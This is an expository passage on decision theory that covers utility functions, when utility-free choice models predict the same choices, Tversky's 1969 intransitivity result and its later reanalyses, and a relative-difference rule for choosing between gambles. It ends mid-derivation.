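# When models with and without utilities predict the same choices, and what that means for inferring preferences

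## Choices, utilities and what makes two models equivalent

A utility function assigns a single number to each option a person might choose, so that the person picks options with higher numbers over those with lower ones. Economists have used the idea since the eighteenth century, and psychologists and neuroscientists later adopted it. Utility functions often reproduce people's choices well. But models that never assign a number to an option as a whole can often reproduce the same choices. In such a model, the chooser might run down a checklist or weigh a difference in price against a difference in quality. When the two kinds of model predict exactly the same choices, observing more choices will not show which one describes the person. The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed this out in 1969 for one large family of models. Researchers have since extended the result, found its limits and debated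 what we can learn from choices about what people or animals value.

### From a ranking to a number

An option is anything a person can choose, and a menu is the set of options on offer in one choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as, roughly, finding it more desirable or choice-worthy. Preferences are complete if the person can rank any two options, with ties allowed. They are transitive if someone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z.

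*Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a customer who prefers ham sandwiches to cheese, cheese to houmous, and ham to houmous. We can build a utility function by scoring each sandwich by the number of others the customer likes less, so ham gets 2, cheese 1 and houmous 0. These scores predict the customer's choice from any menu of these sandwiches. Transitivity makes this method work for any finite set of options. If someone prefers x to y, they also prefer x to everything they like less than y, so x must have a higher score than y.

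If the customer instead prefers houmous to ham, with the other preferences unchanged, each sandwich beats exactly one other, so all three have the same count. No other numbers can represent these preferences either, because ham's would have to be higher than cheese's, cheese's higher than houmous's, and houmous's higher than ham's. So for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

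Only the order of the numbers matters. The customer's 2, 1 and 0 could be replaced with 100, 1 and −7, because any change that keeps the order gives an equally good utility function. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal.

An ordinal scale is not enough to predict choices that involve risk, because it doesn't show how much better one option is than another. Suppose the customer can have cheese for certain, or a coin toss between ham and houmous. If ham, cheese and houmous are numbered 2, 1 and 0, the toss averages 1, the same as cheese. If they are numbered 100, 1 and −7, the ranking is the same but the toss averages 46.5, far more than cheese. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used choices like this to measure utility. In their method, the chance of ham in the lottery is varied until the customer is indifferent between the lottery and the cheese. If that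 chance is 3/4, then on a scale with houmous at 0 and ham at 1, cheese is at 3/4. Someone who prefers to put houmous at 1 and ham at 5 must then put cheese at 4. These are both scales of cardinal utility, and they differ only in zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. On both, the step from houmous to cheese is three times the step from cheese to ham. The method assumes that the customer values a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences meet certain further conditions choose as though they did this.

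A cardinal utility scale is usually derived from preferences over lotteries, but it can also be derived from how people rank differences between options. *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023) gives a proof that starts from such rankings, for example that going from a houmous sandwich to a cheese one is a bigger improvement than going from cheese to ham. This method doesn't involve risk, but it requires more information than a record of which sandwich the customer chose.

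### When choices vary

People facing the same menu twice do not always choose the same thing. Models of choice therefore often predict probabilities, for example that the customer takes ham from this menu 70 per cent of the time.

In a random utility model, the chooser draws a ranking of all the options at random on each occasion and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Strzalecki's *Random Utility* (2025), a chapter in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, covers this model. Suppose a customer choosing a sandwich has the ranking ham, cheese, houmous on 50 per cent of days; cheese, houmous, ham on 30 per cent; and houmous, ham, cheese on 20 per cent. From the full menu, the customer takes ham, cheese and houmous with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If houmous has sold out, the customer takes ham on the days when houmous ranks first, so ham's share rises to 0.7 while cheese stays at 0.3. The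 model allows many patterns of choice, but taking an option off the menu can never make another option less likely to be chosen, because a ranking that puts ham first among three sandwiches also puts it first when one of the others is removed.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a much tighter rule. Each option x has a positive number v(x), and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total on the menu:

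P(x) = v(x) / sum of v over all the options on the menu.

With v at 5 for ham, 3 for cheese and 2 for houmous, the full menu again gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But when houmous sells out, the probability of ham rises to 5/8, or 0.625. Under Luce's rule, the odds between ham and cheese stay at 5 to 3 whatever else is for sale. Doubling every v leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios matter. Luce's rule is a special case of the random utility model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that it is equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which is widely used in economics. Writing v(x) as e raised to the power u(x) converts one into the other.

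A modeller can also introduce randomness by adding noise to each option's utility, by letting the parameters behind the utilities vary from one choice to the next, or by supposing that the chooser has stable utilities but sometimes picks at random.

### What a good fit leaves open

The claim that a utility function reproduces every choice the café customer has ever made is about the record of choices. A second claim is that the customer's actual process of choosing includes a utility stage, a step that gives each whole sandwich a single number, after which the customer compares only those numbers. A third is that the numbers measure how much the customer values each sandwich. People often treat these claims as one, but one can easily be true when another is false.

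The customer may choose purely by habit, taking ham if there is any, otherwise cheese, and otherwise houmous. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the three fit these choices perfectly, even though no one has computed them. An office assistant who buys lunch for the boss may score every sandwich by the boss's tastes. The assistant's choice does involve a utility stage, but we can't infer from its numbers which sandwich the assistant would enjoy.

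How much this matters depends on what one takes a preference to be. Many economists treat it as only a disposition to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, since a person facing a menu has to take something, and the question of a utility stage hardly comes up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, so a person could have or lack it while choosing the same way. Vlaev and colleagues observe that a theory of how the brain chooses cannot stay neutral about what lies behind a choice, as economists can, because those representations and mechanisms are its subject.

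The third claim has long been disputed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method derives utilities for sandwiches from choices between gambles, and it is not obvious that these numbers measure anything when there is no risk. The statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing them with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and the economist Kenneth Arrow dismissed cardinal utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept". *Expected utility* (2002) quotes both remarks and contrasts them with the view of Maurice Allais, the best-known critic of expected utility theory, who was willing to apply cardinal utility where there is no risk. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg go further than Savage and argue that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's cannot be used to characterise a person's utilities or degrees of belief.

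Even someone who sides with Allais has to accept that choices don't fully reveal how much people like their options. The same utility function can fit two people who make all the same choices, including between lotteries, even if one finds the ham sandwich delightful and the other finds it the least bad of a poor selection.

### Equivalent on which data?

Two models are observationally equivalent for a given kind of data if they predict the same data of that kind, so that no amount of it can distinguish them. Models can be equivalent for one kind of data but not for another. The random rankings and the Luce numbers above both give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the full menu, so a researcher who watched the café only on days when it had all three sandwiches could never tell the two models apart. A week of choices without houmous would probably begin to distinguish them, since the random rankings then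 give ham a probability of 0.7 and the Luce numbers give it 0.625.

A proof that two models are equivalent may cover only some menus or some kinds of data. Models that are equivalent for menus of two options may not be for menus of three. They may also predict the same choices but differ on how long people take to choose, or where they look while deciding. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that the classical results on Luce's rule assume either that the researcher has seen choices from every possible menu or that all the menus are pairs, whereas actual datasets usually fit neither description. They work out what Luce's rule requires for an arbitrary collection of menus.

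A quantity in a model is "identified" if the data and stated assumptions determine its value uniquely, or uniquely up to a stated change of scale. Choices among sandwiches identify the order of the customer's utilities but not the size of the gaps between them.

Some equivalences between models with and without utilities are trivial. A lookup table that lists every menu a customer has faced, and what the customer took from each, contains no utilities but reproduces any finite record of choices, even one with cycles. We learn nothing about sandwich eaters from this, because the table would fit any choices they made and predicts nothing about new menus. It also soon becomes too large for a person to remember. Three options make only four menus with at least two items, but ten options make 1,013, and twenty make more than a million.

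Defenders of utility can also make their model fit any behaviour by letting an option's utility depend freely on the menu. They can then assign 1 to whatever the customer takes and 0 to everything else. A milder version of this move appears in arguments about transitivity. Suppose a person compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks, and ends up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others see no reason why such preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the person sees a car, the description of the option should include that change, which removes the cycle. He may be right, but each redescription of this kind also removes a prediction that the utility model could have got wrong.

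An equivalence between a utility model and a model without utilities is interesting when the second model is constrained. It should rule out some patterns of choice, predict choices from new menus using a modest number of parameters, and describe something a person or an animal could plausibly do. Plausibility matters because most researchers admit that choices alone can't prove that there is a utility stage; they infer one because it seems the simplest or most natural psychological explanation of the choices. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) challenges that inference by constructing a rule for choosing between two options, presented as psychologically plausible, that has no utility stage but makes the same choices as a utility maximiser however large the dataset. A lookup table would have matched the choices too, but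 it isn't a plausible psychological explanation, so it wouldn't have challenged the inference. Much of the disagreement about these results is over what counts as plausible, which is partly a matter of taste.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines Martians whose behaviour humans cannot tell from their own. The two species trade and publish in each other's journals, but their psychologists eventually discover that the mechanisms underneath are quite different. The difference is like that between a machine that draws inferences directly from English sentences and one that first translates them into an artificial language with a simpler logical form. Both designs are legitimate, and Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. Finding out which design a machine uses would still require evidence other than its behaviour.

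### Values first, or comparisons first

Vlaev and colleagues classify theories of choice by the role value plays in them, which suggests what a credible alternative to the utility stage might look like.

In value-first theories, each option has a value that doesn't depend on the other options available, and people choose the option with the highest value. Someone who prefers a banana to a sandwich still prefers the banana to the sandwich when an apple is added. Expected utility theory and prospect theory are both value-first. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and give probabilities distorted weights, but each gamble's value still doesn't depend on the other gambles on offer.

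There is evidence that values are not that stable. In one experiment that Vlaev and colleagues describe, people judged what a 50 per cent chance of £200 was worth. When the options were £40, £50, £60 and £70, the most popular answer was £60. When they were £90, £100, £110 and £120, it was £100. If the gamble had been worth a steady £60 or so to these people, most of them should have chosen £90, the lowest option, from the second set.

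Theories of the second type, comparison with value scales, are meant to explain findings like this one. They still have a scale of value, but the menu affects the result. They differ in whether they have a utility stage, which matters here. In some, whole options still receive values, which the other options then modify. In regret theory, for example, the utility of an outcome goes down if the chooser expects to regret having passed up something better. Such a theory keeps its utility stage, since an option can have a number even if that number depends on what else is available. In others, such as decision field theory, only attributes (respects in which options differ, such as price or the probability of winning) have values. The chooser's attention moves from one attribute to another, the differences between the options on each attribute accumulate, and no option ever gets a total.

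The third type uses no scales. Vlaev and colleagues liken it to a pan balance, which shows which of two objects is heavier but not what either one weighs. Their main example is decision by sampling, a theory that three of them, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown, put forward in 2006. The chooser compares an attribute, such as a prize of £200, with a few sums from memory or the current situation, and notes only whether it is larger or smaller. Each favourable comparison adds to a counter for that option, and the chooser picks the option whose counter first reaches a threshold. Most people come across small sums much more often than large ones, so raising a prize from £100 to £200 moves it above many remembered sums, while raising it from £900 to £1,000 moves it above few. The chooser therefore behaves as though each extra pound were worth less than the one before, which is the textbook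 shape of a utility function for money, even though the process contains no such function. This type also includes elimination by aspects, in which the chooser strikes out options that lack some desired feature until one remains.

The second type of theory, comparison with values, is hard to distinguish from the third, comparison without them. Vlaev and colleagues favour comparison, and the gamble experiment does count against fixed values, but its results fit a theory with menu-dependent values about as well as a theory with no values. They list as an open question what evidence could strictly separate the two types. Stable choices would not refute the third type either, because people who keep meeting the same surroundings keep making the same comparisons, which makes their choices look stable.

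Some models of the second type have a utility stage and others don't. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. The first costs £900 a month and is 30 minutes from work, and the second costs £1,000 and is 15 minutes away. One way to decide is to score each flat on rent and on travel, add the two scores, and take the flat with the higher total. Another is to compare the rents and judge that paying £100 more counts 4 points against the second flat, then compare the journeys and judge that saving 15 minutes counts 6 points for it. The second flat wins by 2 points. This method still requires the chooser to value money and time, but the 2 points describe only how these two flats compare. Neither flat has a total of its own that could be compared with a third flat if one came on the market. A model of this kind is utility-free in the sense that matters here, even though it uses numbers. In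 1969, Tversky took up the question of whether the two methods could be told apart from people's choices alone.

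## Tversky's 1969 result: scoring whole options or comparing them attribute by attribute

Both ways of choosing a flat start from the chooser's judgements of how good each rent and each journey is, which we can write as numbers. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave a formula for each way of combining these numbers and worked out when the two formulas lead to the same choices.

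### Adding along the rows or down the columns

Suppose options x and y differ on n attributes. Write x₁ for x's value on the first attribute, such as its rent, and u₁(x₁) for how good the chooser finds that value. In the additive model, the chooser adds up the numbers for each option and compares the totals. The chooser takes x over y, or is indifferent, exactly when

u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) ≥ u₁(y₁) + … + uₙ(yₙ).

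Tversky called this "horizontal" processing because, in a table with options as rows and attributes as columns, the chooser works along the rows. Each option's total is its utility, so this model has a utility stage.

In the additive difference model the chooser works down the columns, or "vertically". On each attribute, the chooser subtracts y's number from x's and passes the result through a difference function, φ, which sets how much a difference of that size counts. Then the chooser adds up the results and takes x over y, or is indifferent, exactly when

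φ₁[u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)] ≥ 0.

Each attribute can have its own difference function. The function has to be continuous and increasing, and an advantage has to count as much as a disadvantage of the same size, so that φ(−δ) = −φ(δ). It doesn't have to be proportional to the difference. Someone might barely care about a £10 difference in rent but care far more than twenty times as much about a £200 difference.

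If every difference function is proportional, or linear, then φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ, where tᵢ is a positive weight for attribute i. The left-hand side of the second formula then simplifies (Σ means "add up over all attributes"):

Σ φᵢ[uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)]

= Σ tᵢ[uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)]

= Σ tᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) − Σ tᵢuᵢ(yᵢ).

If we define a new scale for each attribute, vᵢ = tᵢuᵢ, the last line is the total of x's v-scores minus the total of y's. This difference is at least zero exactly when x's total is at least as high as y's, so the comparison is equivalent to the additive model.

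For example, if the first flat scores 10 for rent and 2 for travel, and the second scores 6 and 8, their totals are 12 and 14, so the second wins by 2. Compared attribute by attribute, the second flat is 4 points behind on rent and 6 ahead on travel, so it again wins by 2. No record of which flats someone takes could show which method they used.

### When comparing attributes leads to cycles

When difference functions are curved, comparing options attribute by attribute can lead to different choices from scoring them whole. Suppose three flats are scored on rent, travel and space, where higher scores are better. Flat A scores 1, 2 and 3, flat B scores 2, 3 and 1, and flat C scores 3, 1 and 2. Every flat totals 6, so an additive chooser is indifferent among them. Another chooser compares the flats attribute by attribute and squares each gap, so a gap of 2 counts as 4. Against B, flat A is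 1 behind on rent, 1 behind on travel and 2 ahead on space, so it wins by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 points. By the same arithmetic, B beats C by 2 points and C beats A by 2 points. This chooser's preferences form a cycle even though the chooser uses all the information about the flats.

As with the cycle of sandwiches, no utility function can reproduce a circle like that, so the additive model always gives transitive choices. Tversky proved how far the additive difference model shares this property:

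- With three or more attributes, its choices are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear.
- With two attributes, they are transitive if and only if the two difference functions are the same apart from a change of unit, that is, φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t.
- With one attribute, they are always transitive.

With only two attributes, choices can match those of someone who simply adds even when the difference functions are not linear, because there are only two differences to weigh against each other. Applying the same curve to both never changes which is bigger. If a flat is 3 ahead on rent and 2 behind on travel, squaring the differences gives 9 and 4, so the flat is still chosen. The rule for gambles in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, which compares relative differences, also uses two attributes.

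The proof, in the paper's appendix, uses cases of indifference. If someone is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, transitivity requires them to be indifferent between x and z. On each attribute, the gap between x and z is the gap between x and y plus the gap between y and z. So if two sets of gaps each balance out to zero, transitivity requires that the set formed by adding them attribute by attribute does too.

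With one attribute this is trivial, since only a gap of zero balances. With two, suppose a gain of a on rent exactly offsets a loss of b on travel, so φ₁(a) = φ₂(b). Making the same trade n times shows that na offsets nb for any whole number n. The same ratio holds for fractions, because if half of a offset anything other than half of b, doubling both amounts would contradict the original trade. Since the functions are continuous, the ratio holds for gaps of every size, so φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) with t = b/a.

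With three attributes, we can hold any one equal and apply this result to the other two, so after a change of units a single function φ serves for all three. Suppose gains of α on rent and β on travel together offset a loss of ψ(α, β) on space. Then φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(ψ(α, β)). The sum of two balanced trades must also be balanced, so ψ must be a weighted sum, pα + qβ. If β is zero, the equation becomes φ(α) = φ(pα), so p is 1, and likewise q is 1. The equation is then φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(α + β). A continuous function with this property is a straight line through zero.

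So if someone uses a rule from this family and chooses transitively among options with three or more attributes, a utility function exists that predicts all their choices, even if they have never given a flat a total score. Someone who scores whole flats would choose transitively, and so would someone who compares rents, then journeys, then floor areas, with linear difference functions.

The theorem covers every option that combines attribute values over a continuous range, but an experiment tests only a handful of them. A chooser with a curved difference function must produce a cycle somewhere in that range, but Tversky warned that the cycle could be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the curve. So a dozen transitive choices don't show that the difference functions are linear. The theorem also assumes that the chooser adds up the differences. Pirlot and Bouyssou, in *Additive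 difference models without additivity and subtractivity*, later characterised a wider family of models that drop this assumption and still allow cycles.

### Reasons to work vertically

Tversky thought that people often compare attribute by attribute because it is easier. Two rents are in the same units, so judging the gap between them is simpler than judging what a rent and a journey are worth together. By his count, scoring two options on n attributes takes 2n judgements across attributes, while comparing them takes only n of these, plus n easy judgements within an attribute. Comparing also makes it obvious when one house is slightly better than another in every respect, which may be hard to see from two separate totals. A buyer can also cancel differences that roughly balance, such as style against location, and then ask only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

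Tversky suggested that people are more likely to score whole options when they see the options one at a time, and to compare options attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one at a time. In his example, an election campaign where each candidate appears alone and goes through all the issues encourages voters to form an overall view of each candidate, while one where every candidate responds to each issue in turn encourages voters to compare them issue by issue. He didn't test this directly, but if he was right, whether a person has a utility stage may have no single answer, because the same voter could use one in some campaigns and not in others.

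### A threshold that produces a cycle

To find cycles in practice, Tversky had to guess the shape of the difference functions. He assumed an extreme shape, in which small differences on the most important attribute are treated as zero.

Suppose an employer is choosing between job applicants on intelligence and experience. The employer cares much more about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. So if two applicants' intelligence scores differ by more than some threshold e, the employer takes the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Three applicants have these scores:

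| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2e | 6e |
| y | 3e | 4e |
| z | 4e | 2e |

The difference in intelligence between x and y is e, which is not more than the threshold, so the employer goes by experience and takes x. The employer takes y over z for the same reason. But x and z differ in intelligence by 2e, which is more than the threshold, so the employer goes by intelligence and takes z. The employer therefore prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

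This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means taking attributes in order of importance, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second. A semiorder is a ranking in which small differences count as ties. Without the threshold, the employer would use experience only to break exact ties in intelligence, and there would be no cycles. The rule is a limiting case of the additive difference model, in which one difference function is close to zero up to e and then jumps.

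A car buyer can fall into the same pattern. In Tversky's example, the buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089 and agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because the price of each seems small next to the price of the car. The car ends up costing $2,593. The buyer might well prefer the basic model in a direct choice between it and the $2,593 car, because the $504 difference seems large.

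Someone with cyclic preferences can be exploited as a "money pump". If they will pay a little to swap x for y, y for z and z for x, they end up with x again and less money. Tversky still doubted that such choices have to be irrational. Comparing attributes saves effort, and he thought it might approximate a person's "true preference" very well in a world that isn't designed to exploit the shortcut. On this view, someone whose choices form a cycle may still have stable values, which the shortcut sometimes misses.

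### The gambles and the college applicants

The first experiment used five gambles. Gamble a gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, up to gamble e, which gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The expected value (the prize times the chance of winning it) rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each gamble was on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore those small differences and choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

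In a preliminary test, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair and three times between a and e. Eight showed the expected pattern. They preferred the gamble with the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, but preferred e to a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

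People's choices vary from trial to trial, so Tversky tested a probabilistic version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they must choose x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students broke this condition. The first student, for example, chose a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85, c over d in 80 and d over e in 85, but chose e over a in 85 per cent. Tversky's statistical test rejected the condition at the 5 per cent level for five of the six. The same kind of test rejected the threshold rule for only one student.

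Another student described the rule almost exactly, saying they chose the bigger prize when two gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to cycles, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The number of people who showed the cyclic pattern depended on the size of the steps. Tversky gave a shorter test to 36 other students, and 13 of them showed the pattern on the original gambles. The number fell to 6 when he doubled the steps in probability and to 8 when he shrank the steps in prize.

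In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions told them that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is close to recommending a threshold. Fifteen students passed a preliminary test for the expected pattern. Tversky estimated each one's threshold from their choices and gave them five new applicants, spaced so that the differences between neighbours fell below the threshold and those between distant pairs above it. Of all the sets of three applicants, 30.7 per cent produced a cycle. The best-fitting transitive probabilities predicted 19.9 per cent and the threshold rule 30.2 per cent. None of the students had noticed the cycles in their choices, and one who was shown the record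 said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

Tversky selected the people most likely to produce cycles and then designed the options to elicit those cycles. This was a fair way to test whether reliable cycles can occur, which was his stated aim, but it doesn't show how common they are. The figures of five in eight and 30.7 per cent therefore don't describe students in general.

### Cycles or changing rankings?

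The paper became the standard reference for intransitive preferences, but its statistics were faulty. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne pointed out that Tversky had compared his test results with the wrong distribution. With a corrected test, they found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that more accurate methods have since raised the number to three.

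A deeper objection is that someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student, Jim, who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so each day's ranking is transitive. But when Jim combines the choices from all three days, they form a cycle, with the adviser taking the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three.

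This is a random utility model, which Regenwetter and colleagues call a mixture model, and it has a constraint of its own. Another student's adviser takes the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time and the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time. Each of those rankings fails on at most 10 per cent of occasions, so both must hold on at least 80 per cent, and on all of those the alumni centre is ahead of the coffee shop. If this adviser takes the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain it. In symbols, a mixture requires

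P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every three options. This is the triangle inequality. For up to five options, when people have to pick one of each pair, data that satisfy all the triangle inequalities always fit some mixture of rankings.

When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the data from Tversky's eight students this way, six had choice proportions outside the limits, but only one was outside by clearly more than chance would explain, and another was borderline. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adjusting the prizes for inflation and adding two further sets of gambles. One student's choices fell significantly outside the limits, in two of the three sets. They concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

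The reanalysis weakens the case against utility, but it doesn't show that the students assigned each gamble a utility before choosing. Most of the data fit a ranking of the gambles that shifts from trial to trial, but much of the same data also fit a fixed rule for comparing prizes and chances.

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who also doubts that threshold rules are common, thinks neither test settles the matter. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputed the assumption that people draw a fresh preference at random for every choice. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives small examples where the tests mislead. Suppose a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, has the reverse cycle another third, and ranks them X, Y, Z the remaining third. The person then chooses X over Y, Y over Z and X over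 Z two-thirds of the time each. These proportions pass both tests, although the person has cyclic preferences most of the time.

The triangle inequality can also fail when there are no cycles. A person with the fixed ranking X, Y, Z who mistakenly picks the lower-ranked option in 10 per cent of choices between X and Y, 10 per cent between Y and Z, and 30 per cent between X and Z will produce the second adviser's figures of 90, 90 and 70. This adviser may therefore just be careless, although Regenwetter and colleagues say that the adviser's rationality is open to question.

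Birnbaum's alternative is to ask each question twice in a short session and treat any change of answer as a slip. If a person slips with probability r each time, the two answers differ with probability 2r(1 − r), so 18 per cent of changed answers implies a slip rate of 10 per cent. A researcher who knows the slip rates can estimate how many whole patterns of answers reflect real cycles. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) applied this method to Tversky's gambles with hundreds of unselected students. For gambles a, c and e, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5 per cent of 417 students had cyclic preferences, and about 1 per cent of another 327 who saw prizes a hundred times larger. Even by a standard like that of Tversky's preliminary test, fewer than 10 per cent qualified, compared with 36 to 44 per cent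 of Tversky's students.

These students saw the chances as numbers. In a second experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez showed some people pie charts without numbers, and cycles became slightly more common but stayed rare. They also considered how pie charts could produce cycles in someone who does use utilities. If two slices that differ by 1/24 look the same size, a utility maximiser will treat the chances as equal and take the bigger prize. The resulting cycle would come from failing to see the difference between the slices, and the chooser would still be scoring each gamble as a whole.

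Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, looked for people who used the same threshold in different sets of gambles. Of 136 people, one had cycles in two sets that a single threshold rule could explain, but that person's answers violated another prediction of such rules. Most people's repeated answers were also not independent of one another, although the tests of Regenwetter and colleagues assume that they are. Many people seemed to change their preferences during the study.

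Cycles do turn up elsewhere. Birnbaum used gambles with three equally likely prizes, such as 15, 15 and 3 against 10, 10 and 10. He designed them to identify people who choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Seven of 22 people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

### A jump or a gradual slide

Most of this debate has been about whether cycles exist. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) asked whether the additive difference model describes the choices. They simplified the model enough to fit it to one person's data by assuming that the strength of preference for the bigger prize changes linearly with the distance between the gambles in the series. The model produces a cycle if this line crosses zero at a distance between one and four steps. In 2024 Ranyard and colleagues compared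 this model with a threshold version, in which the preference stays constant and then jumps.

The choices of the first of Tversky's students show the difference. The table gives how often this student took the gamble with the bigger prize, and how often each fitted model predicts that choice.

| Steps apart | Student's choices | Gradual model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75–85% | 82% | 74% |
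| 2 | 60–70% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 40–45% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

The student's preference shifts steadily from prize to probability, which looks more like weighing one difference against the other than like ignoring small differences. Ranyard and colleagues had data on 90 people from Tversky's experiment and four replications, including 13 who had passed a screening for cycles. A model with cycles fitted best for 34 of the 90. Among those 34, the gradual model fitted best for 23 and the threshold model for two, and the two models did about equally well for the other nine. When the researchers added general transitive models to the comparison, including mixtures of rankings, a model that violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality still had the most support for 26 people.

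The cycles were also fairly predictable. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues could use one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would be cyclic. A model with cycles fitted best for 19 of the 29 people they expected it to fit, but for only 4 of the 31 others they could check. Pure noise seems unlikely to produce that difference. But their models are fitted to choice proportions, so Birnbaum's objection about changing preferences applies to them too.

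It seems likely that a minority of people have cyclic preferences between gambles like these, and that the size of this minority depends heavily on how the gambles look and on the statistical analysis. For everyone else, the lack of cycles is weak evidence about how they choose. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) showed that even some random procedures for choosing among three options produce transitive choices most of the time. The theorem also allows people to compare options attribute by attribute and still be transitive. In a 1977 replication, Montgomery asked people to think aloud, and Ranyard and colleagues quote one who chose a gamble because the drop in the chance of winning was out of proportion to the rise in the prize. We know from this explanation that the person was comparing attributes, which we could not have learned from a set of transitive choices.

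## Choosing between two gambles without computing a utility

Tversky's rewriting works for people who score an option by adding up how good it is on each attribute. But the most familiar way to score a gamble is to multiply the chance of winning by the prize, and a product doesn't split into separate comparisons as easily as a sum does. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models*, Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden extended his result to products. They gave a rule for choosing between two gambles that always selects the one with the higher expected value, without working out what either is worth.

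### Two procedures, one choice

Suppose gamble 1 gives a 0.6 chance of $10 and gamble 2 a 0.4 chance of $14, with nothing for losing. Someone who wants the highest average winnings could go about it like this:

1. Multiply the chance by the prize for gamble 1, which gives $6.
2. Do the same for gamble 2, which gives $5.60.
3. Take the gamble with the higher number, gamble 1.

The other procedure uses relative differences. The relative difference between two numbers is the gap between them divided by their average.

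1. Find the relative difference between the chances: 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
2. Find the relative difference between the prizes: 4/12 = 0.33.
3. Pick the attribute with the larger relative difference, here the chance of winning.
4. Take the gamble that is better on that attribute and ignore the other one. This is again gamble 1.

If gamble 2's prize rises to $16, its expected value is $6.40 and the relative difference between the prizes is 6/13, or 0.46. The attribute to compare is now the prize, and both procedures lead to gamble 2. At exactly $15, both gambles are worth $6, the relative differences in prize and probability are both 0.4, and neither procedure gives an answer.

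Piantadosi and Hayden argue that the second procedure has no utility stage. Each of the first two steps uses only the chances or only the prizes. The third compares attributes, but its result would be the same if the gambles swapped places, so it can't show which gamble is better. The fourth uses a single attribute. They also think the rule is psychologically plausible, because the attribute that differs more between two options probably carries more information about them. A lottery player who always goes for the biggest jackpot will often buy poor tickets, but someone who first checks which attribute differs more will choose as well as someone who computes a utility.

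### Why the procedures always agree

Write P for the average of the two chances and p for half the gap between them, so that gamble 1's chance is P + p and gamble 2's is P − p. In the same way, write the prizes as R + r and R − r. In the first example P is 0.5, p is 0.1, R is 12 and r is −2, because gamble 1 has the smaller prize. Gamble 1 has the higher expected value when

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r).

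Multiplying out gives

PR + Pr + pR + pr > PR − Pr − pR + pr.

The terms PR and pr are on both sides and cancel, which leaves Pr + pR > 0. Dividing by PR gives

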